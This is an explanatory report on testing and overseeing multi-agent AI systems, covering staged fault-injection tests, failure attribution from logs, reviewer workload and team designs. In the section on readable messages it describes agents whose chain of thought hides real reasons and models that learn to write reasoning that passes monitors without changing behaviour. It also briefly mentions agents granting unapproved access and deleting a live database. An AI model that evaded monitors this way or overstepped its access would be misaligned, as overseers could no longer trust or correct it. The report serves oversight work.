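Baselines provide a comparison for the results. If one agent does as well as seven, for example, the company can avoid most of the risks in this report by using one. Capability benchmarks test individual skills the system depends on, such as whether the manufacturer's forecasting agent can read a bar chart in different styles and number formats.

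A red team can give agents contradictory goals, withhold information from them or add a faulty agent to the group. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the red team independent of the developers, whose deadlines give them a reason not to find problems.

### A staged test of the help-desk and coding agents

Suppose the software company wants to let its coding agents file help-desk tickets. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of increasing realism: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

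The company starts with the help-desk agent, one coding agent and 200 invented tickets, 50 of which ask for access that nobody has approved. Neither agent has real tools. If the help-desk agent agrees to 12 of the 50 requests, the company should stop and add a program that checks for approval, because a bigger test would only measure a known fault more precisely. If the agent refuses all 50, it could still agree to as many as 6% of such requests in the long run, but the company has enough reason to move on to a better test.

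The sandbox contains all seven agents with their real permissions, a copy of the code, and tickets from last year. The company first runs ordinary tasks and then injects faults, because many communication faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing for testers to wait for them (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026).

| Injected fault | What the agents should do |
|---|---|
| An invented rule in the staff handbook lets contractors keep access for 90 days | Check the approved policy before changing the accounts program |
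| The help-desk agent's reply arrives 20 minutes late | Wait or do other work, without filing the same ticket again |
| The orchestrator crashes halfway through a job | Stop at a safe point and report what remains |
| A ticket arrives with no requester's name | Return it and ask for the name |
| The database reports success but saves nothing | Read the record back and report the problem |

Testers should run each task several times with a deliberate fault and several times without it, to separate the fault's effect from ordinary variation. They should also vary how long the fault lasts, because retrying will solve a brief outage but not a permanent one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a tool that does this for connections between agents and other software. The tool bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects, which are a better guide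 than testers' guesses. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a handoff and mark the delay in the record, so that nobody later mistakes it for a natural one.

Reid and colleagues suggest measuring whether the system contains each fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. The company could count how many accounts the 90-day rule changes before an agent questions it. It could then give the result to a manager who doesn't know about the injected rule and time how long she takes to find the cause. If she needs two days, the company should improve its records before it goes further, even if the agents handled most of the faults well.

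The company should decide in advance what will stop the test. It might stop after one unapproved grant of access to guest data but tolerate duplicate tickets in 1% of runs. After fixing a fault, it needs to test with new tickets, because success on the old ones may show only that the developers fixed those cases.

Suppose the final version completes 3,000 varied runs without an unapproved grant. Reid and colleagues propose multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from real use. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so the company should start from the upper limit of 0.1%. A factor of five, the upper end of the usual error in OpenAI's predictions, gives 0.5%, and a factor of 21, the worst error, gives 2.1%. Those predictions concerned single replies in ChatGPT, so the right factor for seven interacting agents could be larger still.

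The pilot uses real staff and real systems on a small scale. If the help desk receives 100 tickets a day and the pilot covers 5% of them, four working weeks produce about 100 tickets. If none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, compared with 0.1% from the sandbox, although the pilot's evidence is far more realistic. Matching the sandbox's 3,000 runs would take 600 working days. The pilot is therefore better for finding surprises, such as a kind of request missing from last year's tickets, than for measuring a low failure rate.

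Reid and colleagues also warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems. If a person corrects every confused ticket, nobody learns what the agents would have done next. For the last week of the pilot, the company could reduce supervision to its normal level and limit the agents to actions it can reverse. If the pilot produces a failure that the sandbox did not, the company should stop and find out why before expanding.

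In full use, the help desk handles 3,000 tickets in 30 working days, so the company soon has as much evidence from real tickets as it had from simulated ones. But any failures now affect real accounts. The company should set the software to automatically suspend tickets from coding agents after an unapproved grant, and should test in the sandbox again when the vendor changes the model.

### Why conventional sign-off fits open-ended agents badly

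In conventional risk management, an assessor approves a system after reviewing a full list of what it will do. This works for a program that resets passwords, but not for an agent that must solve whatever problem a ticket describes, because nobody can list the problems in advance and the agent may solve the same one differently each time. Reid and colleagues say that many such systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe.

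Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list every action it can take. They might allow the help-desk agent only to reset passwords and grant access to five named systems. This makes approval possible and suits many routine jobs, but the company loses the flexibility it chose an agent for.

Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities without endorsing either. One is to approve each plan instead of approving the agent. The assessor reviews a specific proposal, such as changing the date format in every hotel's records, and can ask for a test on ten hotels first. However, agents do not always follow their stated plans, and two acceptable plans can conflict, as when one coding agent changes prices to cents and another expects dollars. Reviewing 10,000 plans a day, at one minute each, would also occupy about 21 people full time. Plan approval makes most sense for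 large or irreversible jobs.

Alternatively, the company could start the agent on small, supervised jobs and give it more freedom as it builds a good record, as with an apprentice. This fits the staged test well and doesn't require proof in advance, which no test can provide. But a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the agent's record may no longer apply. A good record on password resets may also be a poor guide to how the agent will handle database changes, because models can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. And if the company runs 20 copies of the agent, they may all share a weakness that has not yet appeared.

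Reid and colleagues add that a company cannot punish an agent or hold it accountable, so a person must accept responsibility for each increase in its freedom. The apprentice model seems more practical for everyday work, provided that an agent's record counts only for the tasks, model version and group of agents that produced it. An assessor can also approve limits instead of activities. The company can list the systems the help-desk agent must never reach and have software block them, even though nobody can list everything the agent might do.

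### Why nobody knows the usual failure rate

A company planning its tests can't learn from public records how often similar systems fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026, after merging duplicates. Only 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The registry also covers agents working alone, so even fewer of these cases involve groups of agents.

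Turning 92 failures into a rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be about one in 11,000 if they carried out a million tasks, but less than one in ten million if they carried out a billion. Nobody has counted the tasks, and nobody knows how many failures went unreported. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot provide failure rates.

Its percentages are also easy to misread because they depend on who publishes reports. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but many records come from security researchers demonstrating a weakness before it has harmed anyone. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. The share was 54% for fully autonomous systems and 8% for assistants, but the two groups also had different mixes of demonstrations and real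 incidents, so the figures don't show that autonomy caused the harm.

Larger databases have the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two public collections containing 3,754 records of AI incidents in total, including some duplicates. It found 979 that might involve agents, but this count was made before checking whether each record described a real agent that had failed. Both collections rely on public reports, which are more likely to cover dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database. Reid and colleagues observe that companies protect their reputations by seldom publishing the smaller failures they find internally, although these would be the most useful to others.

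More reporting would help with part of this. Aviation has a voluntary system, run by NASA, for reporting safety problems. The reports show what kinds of problem exist, but according to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says they cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur. A similar system for agents could improve the choice of tests. For instance, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, begin with an attacker, so a company that relied on it would not test for any of the 92 failures that happened without one.

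The company has to estimate failure rates from its own records. It knows how many tasks its agents carried out, a figure no public database contains, and it can include near misses that it would never publish. But its count includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

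## Why logs and human review miss failures

The software company runs the software that carries out its agents' actions, so it can record nearly everything they do, including every message, command and file change, with the time and the agent's ID. But when a hotel complains about a wrong bill, an engineer still has to work out which of thousands of recorded actions caused it. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can make a bad decision without any such signal, and that the consequences may become visible only many steps later.

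Researchers use the term failure attribution for working out from a failed run's log which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. Reid and colleagues list three obstacles: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or no decisive step may exist. They think better record-keeping can solve the first two. Tests suggest that this is too optimistic, because methods that use language models miss most decisive steps even with full records.

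### Records that leave out what an agent read

Suppose a coding agent changes the free-cancellation deadline in the booking program from 48 hours to 24. The log contains the change and the agent's message that it followed the product specification. It doesn't contain the version of the specification the agent read, and a productivity agent has since edited that document. The engineer can't tell whether the coding agent misread a correct specification or followed an incorrect one.

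This gap is common in research data too. Who&When, a widely used 2025 collection of 184 failure logs, records what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the log. They then collected complete records of 220 failed runs, with each agent's inputs and outputs, its tool results, and the system's design.

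With the full record, an investigating agent named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Accuracy fell to about 54% and 17% when it had only the outputs, and removing the inputs alone caused most of that drop. These tests also gave the investigator the correct answer to the original task, which a company often won't have. Without that answer, accuracy on the full record fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

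The company should therefore log what each agent read, including the version of every file. The log will contain any salaries and medical details the agents read, so it needs its own access limits.

### Finding the decisive step in a complete record

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that planned a trip within a budget. One agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for the two-night stay. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but they did not correct the hotel total. Every step was in the log, but an engineer reading backwards from the failure would first see agents checking the budget and fixing an error, which looks like a reason to trust the budget.

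The 1,140 failed runs in this collection average 156 steps. A typical run continued for 48 steps after the original error, and more than a quarter continued for over 100.

Language models have become better at this work. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first results on Who&When, in 2025, were near random for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the same collection, whose short logs average 9 steps and long logs 29. The table includes a small model from 2024 for comparison.

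| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. We therefore can't use the table to rank the recent models, but even the best of them still miss the step in about half of short logs and three-fifths of long ones.

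Naming the agent at fault is easier than finding the exact step, partly because some agents are at fault more often than others. On LongRCA Bench, always blaming the agent most often at fault in that kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested named the right agent 51.1% of the time, about 11 points better. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is weaker than the leading models, so the best current models could probably do better.

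People also disagree about the cause of a failure. When two annotators read the same LongRCA log independently, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts marked all the steps they judged faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

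From this they argue that models score badly mainly because the tests accept only one answer. They scored each model on how well it ranked the steps that experts had marked, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, where random ranking scores 0.31, which gives the argument some support. On long logs it scored only 0.44, against 0.13 for random ranking, so long logs remain hard even when a test accepts several answers.

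Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a cause. Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a chart, and a checking agent approves the forecast. Zhang and colleagues would blame the forecasting agent, because it introduced the error. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the system could have recovered until the check failed. Both answers are useful, since one identifies a source of errors and the other a broken safeguard. A company that counts failures by agent has to apply one rule consistently, or its figures will depend on who wrote each report.

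Researchers can avoid disputes over what caused a failure by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers introduced one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. These runs are short, averaging 7.5 steps, and a planted error may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves.

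The company can try something similar on its own failures by rerunning the job from a suspect step with a different action. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault only from 30.3% to 33.3%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out one difficulty, which is that every later random choice is made again in a rerun and may turn out differently. If the job now succeeds, the cause may be the new action or a luckier choice by a later agent. To tell which, the engineer has to rerun the job many times in a copy of the system as it was on the day of the failure.

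### An outage that no single step caused

In the following invented trace, four of the software company's agents each schedule a job that uses the booking database.

| Monday | Agent | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Coding agent 1 | Schedules a nightly rebuild of the search index for 02:00 |
| 11:40 | Coding agent 4 | Schedules a nightly check of old invoices for 02:00 |
| 14:20 | Help-desk agent | Schedules a nightly search for unused accounts for 02:00 |
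| 16:30 | Finance manager's productivity agent | Schedules a nightly revenue report for 02:00 |

Each agent looked at last month's figures and found that 02:00 was the quietest hour, when bookings use 20% of the database's capacity. Each job needs another 30%. On Tuesday at 02:00, bookings and the four jobs together need 140% of capacity, and hotels can't take reservations for an hour.

An investigator would normally ask whether the failure would have happened without a particular step. Here it would have, because if any one job had not run, the other three and the bookings would still have needed 110%. All four agents acted sensibly on accurate information, and the log is complete.

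Some methods still assign responsibility in such cases. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, but here the four steps tie. *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages what each step adds over every possible order of the steps. If the jobs start one at a time, the third always causes the overload. Each job comes third in a quarter of the possible orders, so each agent gets 25% of the responsibility.

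That is a fair division, but the engineer still doesn't know what to repair. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute this kind of harm only to the whole set of agents involved. The company needs a limit on the total load that scheduled jobs can place on the database. Nobody wrote that rule, so the log has no entry that would point the engineer to it.

### How much work people can review

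Failure attribution begins after somebody has noticed a failure. To stop a harmful action beforehand, the company could have people approve anything consequential. Suppose 40 agents each take 50 such actions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each:

40 × 50 × 2 = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours a day

That would take nine people working eight-hour days without a break. If each could concentrate for only four hours a day, the company would need 17 people. Reviewing all 807 of its agents at the same rate would take 169 full-time reviewers, more than a fifth of its staff.

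Two minutes may be enough to read an action, but not to reconstruct what led to it. The experts who worked for In and colleagues spent about 31 minutes on each of the longer logs, which averaged 33 steps. At that pace, an average LongRCA log would take almost two and a half hours. This is why Wijk and colleagues used AI tools for most of the reading when they investigated OpenAI's incident.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm during a rapid increase in output. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

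Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the study's preferred estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and other changes at the company account for the rest. The company's total output grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
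|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combining the shares with the growth in output shows that the number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

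He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had fallen and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the code than a new feature. These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measures are coarse. They miss undiscovered faults, outages, and code that will be harder to change later. The share of reversals can also fall because total output is growing, and reversals per developer did rise.

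This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and plenty of new code. The software company's agents may work unattended, whereas AI at this firm mostly helped individual developers. Still, the firm reached its target while a growing part of its code went unread, and its chosen measure, completed pull requests, did not reflect this.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

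When people do review AI-written code, though, they seem to examine it before approving it. At the firm in the study, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones and drew about 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

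### Automation bias and fatigue

An organisation can have enough reviewers and still miss errors. Reid and colleagues describe several well-studied ways that people's scrutiny weakens when they oversee a fast automated process. Reviewers may show automation bias, trusting the system's output too much and no longer forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval can also cause decision fatigue, which wears down their attention until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

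The doubling of silent approvals per reviewer at the firm above fits this description but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. The software company's approval record would be just as ambiguous. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and her record looks almost the same as that of a colleague who catches every harmful action. The company needs to know what share of the harmful actions each reviewer stops, but very few harmful actions come up in normal work.

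Reid and colleagues recommend that a company test its reviewers by adding actions known to be wrong to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The software has to block these actions even if a reviewer approves them. Suppose the company plants 50 in a month and reviewers catch 35, or 70%. They catch 14 real harmful actions in the same month. If they catch real and planted errors at the same rate, there were about 20 real ones and reviewers missed about six.

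That estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to 81%, which means three to eleven missed actions. The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. A plausible request from the wrong person is harder to catch than a ticket that asks for the whole payroll database. And the company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. No reviewer would have stopped any of the four jobs scheduled for 02:00, because nothing was wrong with any of them.

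A second, more realistic test uses old cases. The company gives experts plenty of time to examine them, then compares their findings with what reviewers caught under normal pressure. The difference shows how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload, although the test covers only errors that an unhurried expert can find.

Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and watching for warning signs such as less time spent on each decision or fewer rejections. When the queue exceeds the limit, the software slows the agents down or pauses the less important ones. They recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep practising the work they check. Reviewers must also be able to pause a job or withdraw an agent's access, because someone who can only approve or reject individual requests cannot stop a job that goes wrong between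 requests.

### Choosing which actions people see

Most companies can't review everything, so they sort actions by risk. A program approves small, reversible actions and sends a person any that are irreversible, unusual, or visible outside the company. If only 200 of the 2,000 daily actions need human review, review time falls from 67 hours a day to just under seven, which one reviewer can handle.

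The program will put some actions in the wrong group, and nobody will see those. If it misjudges 1% of the 1,800 actions it approves automatically each day, 18 risky actions a day go through unread. The company can check for this by having a person read a random sample. If she reads 20 a day for 30 working days and finds nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, which could still mean nine risky actions a day. The check would take her only 40 minutes a day, so it is worth doing despite its limits.

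Sorting actions one at a time works least well on failures caused by combinations of actions. Each of the four database jobs was routine and easy to cancel, so a well-designed program would have approved them all. The company needs some rules that apply to totals, such as the load on a database or the number of accounts changed in an hour.

### What readable messages leave out

Reviewers need to be able to read what agents write, and agents generally communicate in ordinary language. But even when every message is clear, the reasoning behind a result may be spread across several agents. For example, one agent might compare the options, another rule some out, and a third act on what is left. No single log then contains the whole argument, so a reviewer has to assemble it from several.

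An agent's account of its own reasons can also be wrong. Many models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that this text may not match the strategy the model follows. The agent in Check Point's experiment, for example, never mentioned the teammates whose rule-breaking had influenced it. Similarly, the help-desk agent might write that it granted access because the ticket was urgent. If it would have granted access even if the ticket had not been urgent, tightening the rule on urgent tickets would not fix the problem.

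Zheng and colleagues looked for information that models hold but don't report. They trained simple programs, called probes, to use a model's internal activity to locate the faulty step in a log. With one small model and short logs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes the answer without stating it. The conclusion may be right, but the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so part of the probe's advantage may come from learning where in a log errors tend to occur. A company that rents a model through its vendor's service also usually can't see the internal activity that a probe needs.

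Chains of thought are still among the best evidence available. A model uses this text to work through its task, and Reid and colleagues note that it can't complete some tasks without writing down certain steps, which a monitor can then read. A written plan to bypass an approval is a good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

Whether this text stays readable depends partly on how the vendor trains the model. Models reason in human language largely because their developers trained them on human writing, which Reid and colleagues call somewhat fortuitous. Developers now also train models to perform well as agents, and that training could favour a shorthand that people can't follow. Training can also make the text a less reliable guide to what the model does. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that passes a monitor's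 checks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour.

Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal. The software company can follow this advice in any tuning it does, but it cannot make the vendor do the same. Reid and colleagues describe keeping reasoning readable as a collective problem, since a vendor that does so may end up with models that perform somewhat worse than those of competitors that don't.

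The company does control the format of its agents' handoffs, so it could add a short summary for reviewers that gives the task, its purpose and the relevant background. The summary would save reviewers from reading whole conversations, but like the booking form, it can be complete and still wrong.

### Interaction graphs and AI-assisted log analysis

An interaction graph is a diagram with a point for each agent and a line for each link between them. It can show in seconds that a coding agent has begun sending tickets to the help-desk agent, a change that might take hours to find in the logs. The graph has to include shared files and systems as well as messages. The four agents in the outage never contacted one another, so a graph of messages alone would show them as unconnected. Adding the database as a point would show a line to it from each of the four agents.

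Even then, a line in the graph shows that two agents are linked but not what passed between them or whether it was harmful. A graph of 807 agents may also have too many lines for anyone to read. Reviewers will need to filter it, and a filter that shows only links that are new this week, for instance, will hide a harmful link that has existed for months.

AI tools such as Docent, which Reid and colleagues mention, can search logs, group similar runs and summarise long ones. Such a tool could group a hundred complaints about wrong bills and find that all the bills date from the same night. These tools can read far more than any team of people, and without them most logs would realistically go unread.

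When a model investigates logs, its conclusions need checking. Judging by the scores for failure attribution, a leading model will probably name the wrong step in about three-fifths of long logs, and it may miss the same things as the agents it investigates. Using several models helps a little. In tests by In and colleagues, the best combination of three models raised the ranking score on long logs from 0.44 to 0.50. A summary can also leave out the one entry that mattered, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that it's missing.

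An engineer can reduce these risks by asking the tool for several possible causes, each with links to the original entries, then reading those entries herself. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct ordinary completed jobs and say where somebody could have intervened. For the 02:00 outage, a good answer would name all four jobs and the missing limit on the database. Blaming only the agent behind the last job scheduled would not be enough, because cancelling that job would not prevent another outage the next night.

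## What full control allows, and what each remedy costs

The software company can prevent another 02:00 outage by capping the load that scheduled jobs may place on the database. It needs nobody's permission, because it owns the database and governs all four agents. But on a busy night, the cap will delay the finance manager's revenue report. Most remedies involve a trade-off like this, starting with the decision about how many agents a job needs.

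### Four ways to arrange a job

Suppose the company wants to find every hotel contract with an outdated cancellation clause. It could write a fixed workflow, in which an ordinary program opens each contract, has a model classify the clause and saves the answer. The company then knows every step in advance, but the program will miss a change that a hotel agreed by email.

A single agent could follow the trail to that email with no handoffs to get wrong. But every file it opens stays in its context, which makes it slower and more expensive to run, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains.

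An orchestrator could give each of six agents a batch of contracts and combine their results. Each agent would start with a fresh context but know only what the orchestrator passed on. Or the six could work as peers, choosing contracts from a shared list and discussing the unclear ones. They wouldn't depend on a single planner, but they could persuade one another to make the same mistake.

### What happens when a team replaces one agent

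*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these designs. The researchers, a different group from the one that measured correlated errors, tested nine models from three vendors on six sets of tasks. Besides a single agent, an orchestrated team and a group of peers, they tested agents that worked separately and had their answers simply joined together. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets.

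| Tasks | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In the sixth set, which used a computer's command line, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and an orchestrated team 27.8%. Across all the sets and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

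The financial tasks suited a team because one agent could read company filings while another searched for news about regulators. The Minecraft tasks were better suited to a single agent, which could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three turns. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

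Orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent. Their use of tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, is less clear. Kim and colleagues say they matched the designs for total reasoning tokens. But they also report that orchestrated teams had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as one agent, with almost the same average success rate, which is hard to reconcile with matched token totals.

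The study also reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for orchestrated teams, relative to 1 for a single agent. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failed tasks, which were only about 1.1 to 1.3. It is also unclear what would count as a coordination failure among separate agents, which never exchange messages. Amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other factors, so these figures aren't a good reason for a company to choose an orchestrator.

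Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less strongly than that. The result that survived their strictest test shows only that teams do better where one agent also does well. The threshold depends on extra agents helping less as one agent improves, and that result did not hold up under the same test. Peers also beat one agent on office work, even though one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Still, the threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on software and command-line work, so it is a reasonable warning against adding agents to a job that one already does well.

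### When splitting the work pays

A single agent looks even better when every design gets the same amount of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs, at equal reasoning budgets, on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

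Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. But the comparison assumes that one agent makes perfect use of a long context, and it doesn't cover agents that bring in new material from their own searches.

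*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calculates when the damage from a long context outweighs the loss from handoffs. In its example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The agent's chance of an error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th, because earlier transactions stay in its context. A chain of agents that each handle five transactions avoids this rise but loses something at every handoff. The table applies the paper's assumed figures and adds a case with worse handoffs.

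| Transactions | One agent gets all right | Chain, 2% loss per handoff | Chain, 10% loss per handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 55% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 19% |

The chain is slightly ahead after ten transactions when handoffs are good, but still behind after 20 when they are poor. Improving handoffs therefore also makes more jobs worth splitting.

In a real test on a ledger task, Anchan and Sen measured the two kinds of loss separately and predicted that a chain of agents would start to outperform a single agent at ten transactions. The chain did outperform it at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, with no fewer than 20 transactions, so they haven't shown that a single agent does better on short jobs.

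A fixed workflow can outperform both a single model and an automatically designed team when its designer understands the job. For *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 588 problems about investors' share trades. GPT-5 solved 57.0% of them by answering each problem five times and taking the majority answer. Automatically designed teams gained at most six percentage points. An expert designed a workflow in which a program sent each investor's data to separate agents and made the final comparison itself. This workflow solved 96.5% at a similar cost.

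The workflow fitted the problems because the researchers wrote both. It still didn't help GPT-4o, because that model kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic. The software company knows its monthly invoices well enough to design a similar workflow for them, but it doesn't know what the next help-desk ticket will be about.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a case in which an orchestrator helped considerably. The orchestrator plans a search, starts three to five sub-agents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task, naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, was easy to divide by company.

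The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in results on a web-research test. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from extra computing rather than from teamwork. The sub-agents still gave the system a way to use that computing, because their separate contexts could together hold more than a single agent's. Using this many tokens may make sense for a market study but not for resetting a password.

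Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When sub-agents were given a vague instruction to research a semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent state each sub-agent's objective, output format and boundaries, and limited simple questions to one agent. Its post about the system also judged most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, although Carlini used 16 agents to write a compiler for the company the following year.

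### How the remedies conflict

After choosing a design, a company still has to choose its safeguards, which can work against one another. Reid and colleagues (2025) leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a failure would do there. The illustrative figures below show how the software company might decide.

A stricter handoff form stops good requests along with bad ones. If a new required field sends back 80 of every 1,000 travel requests, and each takes $5 of staff time, the field costs $400. If ten of those 80 would have become wrong bookings at $500 each, it saves $5,000. But if it prevents only one such mistake in 2,000 requests, it saves $250 per 1,000, which is less than the $400 it costs. The company could add a box for unusual requests, but whatever an agent writes there could again be misunderstood.

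Using several vendors' models reduces shared errors but makes maintenance harder. If each of three vendors updates its model four times a year, the company has to put 12 updates through staged testing instead of four. Mixed teams may also perform worse. In 13 trials that Kim and colleagues ran on web research tasks, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model, while mixed groups of peers scored two points above. Weaker members probably explain much of the gap. The company could keep one main vendor and use a second only to review the changes where a shared mistake would do the most harm.

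An orchestrator gives the company one place to set priorities, but the whole job can stop if that agent fails. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent had to wait for its slowest sub-agent and couldn't redirect the others in the meantime. It saved its plan outside its context, and a company could use such a file to restart a job after a crash. The workers could also message one another, but when Kim and colleagues combined an orchestrator with peer messages, the average number of turns rose to 44.3 and the rate of coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

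Approval adds waiting time as well as work for reviewers. A job with 20 one-minute steps takes 20 minutes. If four steps need approval and a manager takes half an hour to answer each time, it takes two hours and 20 minutes. While it waits, an agent has to either keep its claim on the files, which blocks other agents, or release them and risk that the approved change no longer fits. Before making the change, the software should therefore check that the files still match the version the manager saw.

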